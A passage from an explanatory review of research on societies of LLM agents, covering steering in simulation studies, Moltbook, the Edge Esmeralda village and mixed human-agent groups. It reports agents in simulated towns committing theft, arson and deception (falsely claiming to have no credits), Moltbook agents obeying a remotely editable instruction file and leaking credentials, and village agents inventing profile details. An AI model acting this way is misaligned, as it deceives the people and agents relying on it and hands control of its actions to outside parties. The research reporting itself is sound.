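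Conversation alone made hardly any difference. Adding personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points and hiding the relationships lowered it by 26, which supports the idea that the original agents were acting out a theory they recognised. But the auditors also had their agents describe their feelings in words, which software then scored as positive or negative, and this change in measurement may explain some of the fall. Their claim that balance "vanishes" is too strong. Three agents hold six opinions of one another, which can combine in 64 ways. If both members of each pair must feel the same, only five of these are balanced, so random opinions would produce balance about 8 per cent of the time.

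In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original agents had to relay it "as accurately as possible", and their messages kept their meaning well. When the auditors removed those words, the meaning drifted faster. These chains did not differ significantly from others whose agents had to be as inaccurate as possible, but the difference was close to significant ($P = 0.079$), so this is weak evidence that the two behave alike. Removing the words at least made the agents more like children playing the game, who usually garble the message.

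The herding experiment asked GPT-4o-mini 2,152 multiple-choice questions and told it how many others had chosen a different answer. Herding weakened when the auditors replaced this tally with a short discussion in which other agents argued for that answer. The odds that an agent switched were about 1.5 times higher with the tally than with the discussion. For example, if 40 per cent switched after a discussion, about 51 per cent would switch after reading the tally.

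The broad pattern survived in the network experiment, which De Marzo and two other colleagues published in 2023. Each new agent picked up to three friends after seeing how many friends everyone already had, and a few agents became extremely popular. In the auditors' version, newcomers didn't see these counts. They talked to every existing agent and chose on the basis of a one-sentence impression. A few agents again became extremely popular. In both versions, the share of agents with at least $k$ friends fell roughly as

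$$k^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

with $\alpha$ at 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within chance. Doubling the number of friends roughly halves the share of agents who have that many. The auditors used 300 agents instead of 2,500, because everyone now had to talk to everyone, and with so few agents it is hard to tell this pattern from other lopsided ones.

The auditors conclude that reported phenomena often vanish or reverse, but most of these changes are less drastic. The reproductions also compare one simulation with another, so they provide little evidence about which is closer to people. Since people do show confirmation bias, 33 per cent could be further from the human figure than 56 per cent. The reruns do establish that researchers can't credit a result to agents' social behaviour when one sentence in the prompt accounts for so much of it. The experiments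 used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and newer ones may respond differently to the same sentence.

### Claims about people and claims about agents

The auditors criticize studies that claim to show how people behave. They exempt research that is only about how a population of agents behaves, so Vaid's study of cheating doesn't depend on whether human programmers would have copied the cheat. In the conformity experiments in the previous section, De Marzo and colleagues gave agents no persona and a bare list of opinions, which would be a serious fault if they were describing citizens.

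This exemption makes the 2.4 per cent harder to interpret, because the audit could include studies that made no claim about people. No study of an open-ended agent society met the realism criterion, but some may not have aimed to describe humans. Unawareness can matter even in research on AI populations, because agents that recognise a test may behave differently in actual use.

Deliberately giving agents a human trait for a study also doesn't count as steering. A study of how selfish people share a resource has to make its agents selfish, but it can't then present their selfishness as a finding.

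Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), argue that some steering is unavoidable. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

$$f(t) = [p + qF(t)]\,[1 - F(t)].$$

$F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, $f(t)$ is the share who adopt it next, $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other people. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, 1 per cent of people adopt at the start and about 4 per cent adopt in the year after half already have the product. A researcher could replace the formula with two agents, Novy the enthusiast and Stony the traditionalist, who talk once a year. Without instructions, they may discuss the weather. The researcher therefore tells them to talk about the product, then to reach a decision within ten exchanges, and each instruction leaves less for the agents to decide.

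In such cases, the auditors ask whether the simulation would still run without the sentence. This test permits a limit of ten exchanges but rules out "trust your friends", because the simulation would run without it. An instruction to evaluate the product is a borderline case because it keeps the conversation on topic but may also make Stony more thoughtful about gadgets than a real traditionalist would be.

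### How people and models change their minds

In nearly every simulation of opinion, an agent reads messages and updates its view. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this step alone in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then answered again. Six models simulated each participant individually, using a persona, the participant's first answer and the same comments.

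Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction. But their errors about individuals were considerable, averaging from 0.64 points on a five-point scale for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3. GPT-5 Mini leaned least, by 0.01 points, because its mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out, but its individual error was the second largest, at 0.82. Many participants didn't change their minds, so a program that repeated everybody's first answer might also do fairly well.

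The models changed their answers more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and most of them produced too many neutral answers. They also couldn't predict which comments a participant would find convincing. This was hard to predict because participants disagreed a lot about the comments.

The wording of the topic affected some models more than people. After simulated participants run by Gemini read the comments, their support fell by 0.54 points if they had seen the claim that everyone should receive a basic income, but by only 0.05 if they had seen the opposite claim. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

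All six models failed when they had to guess a participant's first answer from the persona, and they then got the second answer wrong as well. In a test with three of the models, leaving out age, education and personality made no consistent difference as long as the model had the participant's real first answer. Most opinion simulations give the model these details but have it make up the first answer.

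Even a simulation that starts from real opinions uses them only in the first round. In each later round, agents start from the opinions the model generated in the round before. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy simulation drift. Suppose 100 people strongly oppose a bypass and never change their minds, but in each round a tenth of the simulated people who are still strongly opposed soften a little. After ten rounds, only about 35 of the simulated people would still be strongly opposed. A researcher could easily conclude that the platform had softened their views. Pohl and colleagues measured only one update, so how fast real simulations drift is still unknown.

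### Societies that are too agreeable

Groups of agents also tend to be nicer and more alike than groups of people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared group chats generated by eight models with recorded human chats. The agents' messages were more positive and more similar to one another. The first topic raised also tended to dominate. In one chat, the agents kept talking about picnics and relaxation after an early mention of a park. Models built to reason before answering repeated themselves somewhat less. The human chats came from collections made for research, where people are probably more polite than in real disputes, so the gap may be wider in such disputes.

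When the models invented the participants, they gave them an unusual mix of jobs. Farm work and elementary jobs such as cleaning employ about 40 per cent of the world's workers but made up at most 6.4 per cent of the roles. Professionals are 10 per cent of the real workforce but made up between 27 and 62 per cent of the simulated one. They also accounted for 52 per cent of the occupation mentions that Bian and colleagues counted in books, so the models may have picked up the slant in training. Researchers can correct the jobs by drawing personas from a census. The cheerfulness is harder to remove, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and Bian and colleagues found that these ratings favour positive answers.

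*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it among agents than among people. This can hide the conflicts that a consultation is supposed to find. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem, without measurements, by describing a simulated town hall on compulsory flood insurance. Agents playing rural residents, planners, coastal residents and poor renters all come to support one subsidy plan, citing equity and resilience. None of them mentions that people might lose their homes or their income from land. The risk to human agency is that a council could believe it had consulted renters when their main objection never came up.

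### Five towns with the same rules

Agents don't always get along, however. Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, built five simulated towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models. Agents needed energy to survive and could vote on new laws. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software didn't prevent them.

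Fortune (2026) gives the crime total for the Grok town. The totals for the Gemini and GPT-5 mini towns come from a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026). For the mixed town, the company's breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, but Huxiu reports 352.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Assaults, thefts and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
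| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The Grok town died out within four days. The GPT-5 mini agents committed almost no crimes, but according to Huxiu they failed to earn enough credits to buy energy. In the Claude town, 98 per cent of 332 votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues classify as rubber-stamping. The town was peaceful, but agents deceived their neighbours by saying they had no credits left and would shut down when, according to the town's ledger, they still had some. The 18 deceptions exclude 11 that were part of experiments the agents had announced.

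A language model searched the logs for deception, and Akkil and colleagues checked its findings against the records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases it had flagged in the mixed town. In some of the others, an agent had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. This is another reason for caution about the PIMMUR audit's figure for steering, which also depends on language models' reading of text, with no ledger to check it against.

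Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. That is plausible, but only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, and the published figures come from one run per town. The company says repeated runs had broadly the same outcomes. It used cheaper models and warns against treating the results as a ranking.

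The towns don't forecast how human towns would behave, and they are a warning to anyone who wants to make such forecasts. If a government tested a draft constitution on ten agents, the constitution might appear to bring peace with one model and to wipe out the population within days with another.

### The case for using simulations anyway

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept many of these criticisms and argue that researchers can overcome them. They say simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please, reach humanlike answers in ways that people don't, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. One of their examples is a game in which each player receives the 11 to 20 points they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20,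 while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

Their best evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. This is a strong result, but it concerns how separate respondents react on average, so it supports using models to compare messages or survey questions much more than it supports using them to simulate towns. Michael Bernstein, a co-founder of Simile, co-wrote the paper.

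Anthis and colleagues suggest giving models richer information about each person, or asking a model to predict as an expert would instead of playing a role. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. This is reasonable if an experiment with people follows, since a false positive then leads to one failed experiment. False negatives are harder to notice, because a researcher may never ask real renters about a housing cooperative if simulated renters show no interest in it. She could guard against this by testing a few rejected ideas on people too.

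### What a convincing validation would contain

Suppose a council planning an online debate on a bypass wants to know whether sorting comments by date instead of popularity would make the debate less one-sided. A researcher offers to test this with agents. Before running the simulation, she should write down what it is meant to predict, for which residents, and how large an error the council could tolerate.

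She then needs people to compare the agents with. She could recruit 40 small groups of residents, randomly assign half of the groups to each feed, and record everyone's opinion before the debate and after each round. The agents should start from the residents' real opinions and see comments under the same two rules. She can adjust the simulation using 20 of the groups and test it on the other 20. Because the debate is new, the models can't have read about its outcome in training.

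The comparison has to cover individual steps as well as the final result, including whether agents change their minds as often and by as much as residents do, and whether they write similar comments. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated users with what real users did instead of judging whether they seem plausible. She could also change a premise, as Li, Wu and colleagues recommend. If the government offers to pay for the bypass, agents that objected to the cost should reconsider, but those that objected to the noise should not.

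For the groups as a whole, she should compare the spread of opinions as well as the average. Above all, she should compare the effect of changing the feed, because the council asked about that. A simulation can get the final opinions right under one feed and still be wrong about what happens under the other. To justify the expense of a language model, the simulation's forecasts should also beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that nobody changes their mind or that everyone moves towards the group's average.

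Next, she should repeat the runs with several models, reworded prompts and a different order of turns, and delete any sentence that might give the result away. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for this kind of check. If date order helps with one model and hurts with another, she should tell the council, even if one of the models fits the residents well. When the fit is poor, *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) proposes comparing the results across all reasonable settings. If no setting produces results close to the data, the design is probably at fault, and more work on the prompt won't help.

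Finally, she should publish the prompts and logs so that residents who doubt the result can look for the sentence that produced it. By then, the council will have heard from real residents about both feeds and will hardly need the simulation to choose between them. The simulation becomes useful for the next decision, perhaps about a third feed. The less that decision resembles the one she tested, the sooner she will have to ask people again.

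## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. Its agents belong to thousands of owners who configure them separately, whereas a researcher who runs a simulation writes every agent's instructions.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Researchers have since tried to find out who was behind those posts and whether the agents influence one another.

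### How an agent takes part

Most agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an LLM agent running on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner installs a "skill", a text file with instructions for using Moltbook. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and the owner confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs. The skill also instructs the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat, a checklist it works through each time a timer runs out. The entry is an instruction to download another file from Moltbook's server and follow it. That file guides the agent through reading the feed and invites it to comment or write a post.

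Agents can vote posts up or down, and the feed can rank posts by score. Compared with the simulated town, each owner's timer acts as a small scheduler and the feed acts as the exposure rule. Whoever runs Moltbook can edit the file that agents download at any time, and the agents follow the new version at their next check. An owner who installs the skill therefore lets a company regularly send instructions to a program on their own computer.

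An agent's owner can tell it what to post at any time. A person can also post without an agent by sending a web request with the account's key. In Moltbook's first days, the security firm Wiz found the site's database open on the internet, with keys for about 1.5 million agents. Anyone who found the database could have posted as any of them. Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset the keys.

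The database also showed that about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts they examined were linked to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71 per cent of those accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could easily have opened many of them.

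In February Moltbook added a maths puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can solve faster than a person. A person can get round it by giving the puzzle to a chatbot, so a correct answer shows that a model was involved at some stage, but not whose idea the post was.

### Separating owners from agents

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by timing. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner may give orders at any hour. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average:

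$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts is 0 for three gaps of four hours and 1.06 for gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this test, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

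The test probably misses many agents that acted alone. The heartbeat only invites an agent to post. If an agent posts at random at a share $p$ of its checks, its gaps have

$$CV = \sqrt{1-p},$$

so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of them. An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks scores 0.87 and lands in the middle group, even if its owner never intervenes.

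Moltbook also shortened the time between checks from four hours to half an hour on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that waits four hours ten times and then half an hour forty times has followed its timer perfectly, but it scores 1.17 and counts as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents acted irregularly, but at a pace that only software could keep up, so uneven timing doesn't show that a person was typing. These agents aren't clearly autonomous either, because somebody may have written a script for them.

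Li's main check on the method uses the shutdown after the leak. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Owners had to renew their agents' access afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that agents steered by hand came back first, but an owner who renewed access quickly may still have left the posting to the agent. Elsewhere, Li gives a conflicting explanation for a high share of regular agents in the first three days, saying that timer-driven agents resumed before the owners did.

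### Where the viral posts came from

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in its share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
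| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |

Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents counted as autonomous, so if the four classified first posters had been picked at random, there would be a 51 per cent chance that none was autonomous ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$).

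The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret, because a theme can become rarer even if owners hadn't been prompting it. "My human" became almost four times rarer, yet Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Themes may also have declined because fads fade, or because promotional posts took up more of the forum after the restart.

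Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, provided more direct evidence. According to Li, he found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This discredits those screenshots, but it doesn't show who was behind the nearly 15,000 posts and comments about consciousness, since one prompted post can set off thousands of unprompted ones. Language models have also been trained on plenty of science fiction in which machines become conscious, and it takes little prompting for them to write more of it.

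Timing is stronger evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of Li's initial collection, and almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to keep to such timing by chance. Covert operators use similar methods on human platforms.

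Most posts on Moltbook probably have several authors. The owner writes the agent's personality file, Moltbook suggests topics, other agents write the posts the agent reads, and the model generates the text. The owner may also have requested that particular post. The best record of this is on the owner's computer, where neither Moltbook nor its readers can see it. Li proposes experiments in which researchers know which agents had human prompts. These could show how often the timing test is wrong, but readers still could not check an individual post.

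### A crowd that resembles Reddit

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook from its launch to 6 October, the longest period of any study here. The dataset contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. The number of active agents peaked at around 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than 90%, though agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day in the autumn.

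As on Reddit, a few posts and communities attracted most of the activity. Attention to a post also faded over time. The percentage growth in its comments each half-hour was roughly inversely proportional to its age, a pattern other researchers had found on Twitter.

Upvotes behaved differently. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grew with the number of comments $n$ as

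$$\text{upvotes} \propto n^{0.79},$$

so a discussion ten times as large had only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the age of the post or contentious content could explain this, and none did.

The similarities to Reddit may come from Moltbook's design, which copies Reddit's, so they are weak evidence that the agents socialise as people do. A feed that favours popular posts concentrates attention on them whoever is reading, as the simulated platform with 500 users showed. The agents may also copy majorities, as they do in controlled tests. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the shared design makes the two sites comparable. That helps in interpreting the differences between them, which are more likely to come from the participants.

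### Whether agents change one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) followed individual agents to see whether contact with others changed them. They defined socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. They used software that converts each post into a point in space, with posts of similar meaning close together.

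To test whether agents learn from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and found the average position of the three with the highest scores ("best") and the three with the lowest ("worst"). They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts had moved towards the best and away from the worst:

$$\text{progress} = (d_{\text{next, worst}} - d_{\text{now, worst}}) - (d_{\text{next, best}} - d_{\text{now, best}}),$$

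where $d$ is the distance between the average positions. If an agent starts at a distance of 0.30 from both and ends at 0.35 from the worst and 0.25 from the best, its progress is 0.10. The real scores averaged almost exactly zero and looked the same as when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post had no visible effect on an agent's later posts either. The most influential agents changed from day to day, and when the researchers asked on the forum who mattered there, the replies didn't agree and often named accounts that didn't exist.

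*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month, reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that agents respond strongly to social rewards. Among agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, about 60 per cent of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one. If upvotes made no difference, the most upvoted post would fall halfway through on average, so 60 per cent is only modestly higher than expected. Among agents with little karma, the share was about 35 per cent, so they posted less after their most upvoted post than before it. Agents that keep posting for longer also have more time to collect karma, so upvotes may not explain the higher share even among the agents with the most karma.

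Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of agents wrote posts less like their declared persona after their most upvoted post. But agents drifted from their personas during their first week anyway, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of upvotes from that drift. The shuffled votes in the socialization study are a better control. The two studies' results are also compatible, since an agent can post more often after a successful post without making its later posts more like it.

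### Complaints about spam

The strongest evidence for shared norms on Moltbook comes from agents' complaints about spam. Agents were "minting" a token called mbc-20 by posting lines of code, and these posts made up 57 per cent of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and 96 per cent on 9 February. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the spam in 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of these were complaints. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations". Some complaints came from communities that the spam had never reached.

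Feng and colleagues call this enforcing norms, but they show only that agents objected. Minting posts outnumbered complaints by almost 2,000 to one, and there is no evidence that a complaint made any agent stop minting. Moltbook's operators had more success. On 14 February they added a line to the skill file forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 per cent, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Other posts also declined, so the share of cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, and it later rose above 50 per cent.

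### Conversations that go nowhere

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and concluded that the site has the form of a social network without the function. Post authors never returned to comment in 91 per cent of threads, whereas Reddit authors take part in 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. Only 3.3 per cent of the connections between commenting agents went both ways. Software trained to recognise arguments detected no argumentative link between 65 per cent of comments and what they replied to, and it detected disagreement in only 0.01 per cent of comments.

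The agents brought in little outside information. Of 971,325 links, 290 went to Wikipedia and 1,439 to arXiv, the archive of scientific papers. Community names were a poor guide to content. The travel community, for example, contained no posts about travel. Almost two-thirds of all posts went to the "general" community, the one used in every example in Moltbook's instructions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared old versions of the instruction files with what agents did next. When new agents were limited to 20 comments on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. The researchers infer that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore gentle advice.

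A redesign around 1 March fits this only partly. The new checklist made answering replies to an agent's own posts the top priority, yet agents still took part in about 13 per cent of their own threads. An explicit instruction to upvote raised the share of comments with an upvote from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The number of posts halved after the company added an instruction to the file not to post "just because it's been a while", which reads more like advice than a hard limit. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and the agents may have needed longer to adapt. But the company that edits the file has more influence over this society than any of its members.

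### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Period in 2026 | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | Patterns in the whole crowd | Mostly like human platforms |
| Li and colleagues | First weeks | Lasting change in each agent | None found |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Reactions to votes, spam and hostility | Some human-like reactions |
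| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Conversation and shared information | Very little |

These results conflict less than the titles and abstracts suggest. A crowd can produce the same statistics as Reddit without any member learning from another. The studies agree on reciprocity, where they measure nearly the same thing. Feng and colleagues found 2.9 per cent, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent, and *The Moltbook Illusion* reports 1.1 per cent. All are far below the figures for people, though the 22 per cent figure for Twitter counts users who follow each other rather than users who reply to each other.

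Some of the disagreement comes from which posts the researchers counted. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 86 per cent of threads nobody replied to a comment. De Marzo and colleagues put the figure at 13 per cent, but they looked only at threads with at least 25 comments. Most threads are tiny, and a thread with two comments has little chance to branch. De Marzo and colleagues also removed posts that bots had flooded, which held about half of all the stored comments. More than half of the posts on Moltbook were lines of code for minting a token, and counting such posts makes a forum look less sociable.

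The studies' definitions also differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no disagreement using software that looks for opposing arguments. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to look for antagonism, and classed 3.6 per cent of comments under peaceful posts and 13.7 per cent of those under hostile posts as hostile. An insult with no argument in it would count only in the second study.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether posting there is meaningfully social or an "as-if performance". Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, consider comparisons with human networks not very useful, because agents have other motives and ways of communicating. That is sensible if the aim is to understand agents, but when newspapers report that agents have founded a religion, readers need the comparison to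 judge whether anything like a human congregation exists.

Chirper.ai, an earlier network for AI agents, is similarly hard to compare with a human network. Its roughly 65,000 agents ran on models the site provided and, according to Li and colleagues, had no memory of their own. A natural human counterpart is Mastodon, where people post on many independently run servers and mostly read posts in chronological order. If agents on Chirper.ai wrote more abuse or followed fewer accounts than people on Mastodon, the cause could be the models, the missing memory or the sites' different rules. Moltbook and Reddit are a closer match in design, but nobody can say how many of Moltbook's participants are people.

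### A village where agents made introductions

Agents on Moltbook mostly talk to other agents for no particular purpose. Edge Esmeralda (2026), a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, tested a practical use for agents in June 2026 by offering every attendee a personal agent running on OpenClaw. The organisers wanted to know whether such agents could help a real community deliberate, coordinate and govern itself.

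According to *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report by Cosmos Institute, one of the partners, 239 agents took part over four weeks. People sent them 4,866 messages, or about 20 per agent. A matching service called Index Network found 9,688 possible connections between residents and suggested 572 of them. People accepted 147, meaning they began chatting but did not necessarily meet.

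Huxiu describes one introduction, in which the agent of a resident who needed help with design looked for a designer and contacted her agent. The two agents exchanged information about their owners, and once both judged the match worthwhile, each suggested it to its owner. The resident then walked up to the designer and said his agent had told him to come and talk. About 35 requests were about dating, including one for a single person who read philosophy of mind, climbed at weekends and was serious about starting a family.

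Agents also helped spend a community fund on their owners' behalf. The money went to 3D-printing material, fellowships, a study of trauma imaging and a bucket hat that Cosmos Institute calls "deliberately strange". On a forum that residents built for them, agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution.

Some of Moltbook's problems reappeared on a small scale. Huxiu reports that two apparently different agents in one discussion were posting from the same account. Another agent proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions, but several others opposed the idea. Some residents discovered that their agents had invented details in their profiles, which matters when another agent relies on the profile to decide whether two people should meet.

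The organisers' figures don't show how well the matching worked. Only about 150 people were expected on site at any one time, and they shared talks and workshops, so some of the 147 pairs would probably have met anyway. A fair test would give half the residents agents that make introductions and compare how many useful acquaintances each half made.

### How much of the choice to hand over

Residents of the village could decline any introduction, so they kept the final choice, but only from a short list. They accepted about a quarter of the suggestions they saw, and 94 per cent of the possible connections were never suggested. Most of those were presumably poor matches, and 9,688 introductions would be too many for anyone. But residents had no way to notice when a good match was missing from their suggestions.

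Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) work at Spotify on recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, products or people. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, they describe a "delegation spectrum" that runs from decisions people make themselves, through decisions for which an agent draws up a shortlist, to decisions the agent makes and carries out. Delegation works best when people can state what they want in advance, software can check the result, and a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo.

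| | Reordering printer paper | Introductions in the village | Posting on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner state what they want? | Yes | Partly | Often there is no stated aim |
| Can software check the result? | Yes | No, the people have to talk | Not without an aim |
| What can a mistake cost? | Little | Little for a chat, more for a relationship | Usually little, but a leaked password can be serious |
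| Who decides? | The agent | Agents shortlist, people choose | Usually the agent |

The printer paper example comes from Abdollahpouri and colleagues. The village fits the middle range because someone can ask for a climber who reads philosophy but only finds out in conversation whether they like each other. Moltbook is at the automatic end but doesn't meet the conditions for it. Some of the results are harmless, such as agents writing about travel in the wrong community, but Zerhoudi and colleagues also found posts that exposed keys and other login credentials.

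The spectrum is an untested proposal about one person choosing among options, whereas an introduction involves two people and two agents. If the designer's agent had turned the request down, the resident would never have heard of her, and she would never have known he had asked. Each owner can give their own agent different instructions, but neither can appeal against the other agent's decision. In an ordinary village he could have met her at lunch, and that remains possible as long as people don't leave all introductions to agents.

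Giving residents some control over the shortlist would be fairly easy. An agent could show its owner the matches it had rejected and why, if the other person agreed. It could also add a few randomly chosen rejected matches to its suggestions. If residents accepted these about as often as the recommended ones, the agents' judgement would add little, and residents would have good reason to ask for a longer list.

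## Experiments with humans and agents in the same group

The agents in the Edge Esmeralda village introduced people and then left them to talk. In a mixed group, LLM agents stay and take part alongside humans. Researchers have begun to run experiments with such groups, choosing how many agents join and recording what everyone writes. In one experiment, people agreed less with the description their group ended up with when most of the group were agents than when most were human.

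### Describing one shape 40 times

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Lin Chen and colleagues had groups of 24 play an online game about a tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each round, the software paired participants at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores, which encouraged them to settle on shared wording, but any wording would do. Over 40 rounds with changing partners, a group could develop a convention, as all-agent groups did in the naming game.

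The human participants came from Chinese universities, and the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images. The researchers told the participants that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

To measure consensus, software turned each final sentence into a list of numbers, $e_i$, that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

$$C = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

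With $N = 24$ there are 276 pairs, and $C$ is 1 if every sentence has the same meaning. The published formula also corrects for each participant's usual style, but the corrections cancel out in the group average.

| Agents in the group | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | Agent pairs | Measured consensus | Consensus from pair counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 276 | 0 | 0 | 0.695 | 0.70 |
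| 3 (12.5%) | 210 | 63 | 3 | 0.751 | 0.63 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 120 | 128 | 28 | 0.534 | 0.58 |
| 12 (50%) | 66 | 144 | 66 | 0.594 | 0.58 |
| 18 (75%) | 15 | 108 | 153 | 0.725 | 0.67 |

Consensus rose by 8 per cent with three agents, fell by 23 per cent with eight and by 14.5 per cent with 12, and recovered with 18. Chen and colleagues explain that a few agents adapt to people and help them agree, a medium number work against them, and a large number draw people towards the agents' wording.

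The last column shows how much of this pattern could come from the mix of pairs. It is calculated from illustrative final similarities that are the same in every group: 0.70 for two humans, 0.85 for two agents, and 0.40 for a human and an agent. These fixed values produce the dip and most of the recovery because mixed pairs are most common in the middle groups. With 18 agents, more than half the pairs consist of two agents, whose sentences were already much more alike than people's before the first exchange. If those pairs averaged 0.85, the others would need to average only 0.57 to give the measured 0.725. Separate averages for the three kinds of pair would show how far the people had converged.

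The study also had only one group for each mix of people and agents. It recruited 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five conditions, just enough for one group each. The differences between groups have very small p-values, but members of a group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so these tests can't show that a second group with the same mix would behave similarly. The 8 per cent rise with three agents, which the pair counts don't explain, could have occurred because this group happened to find a good description early.

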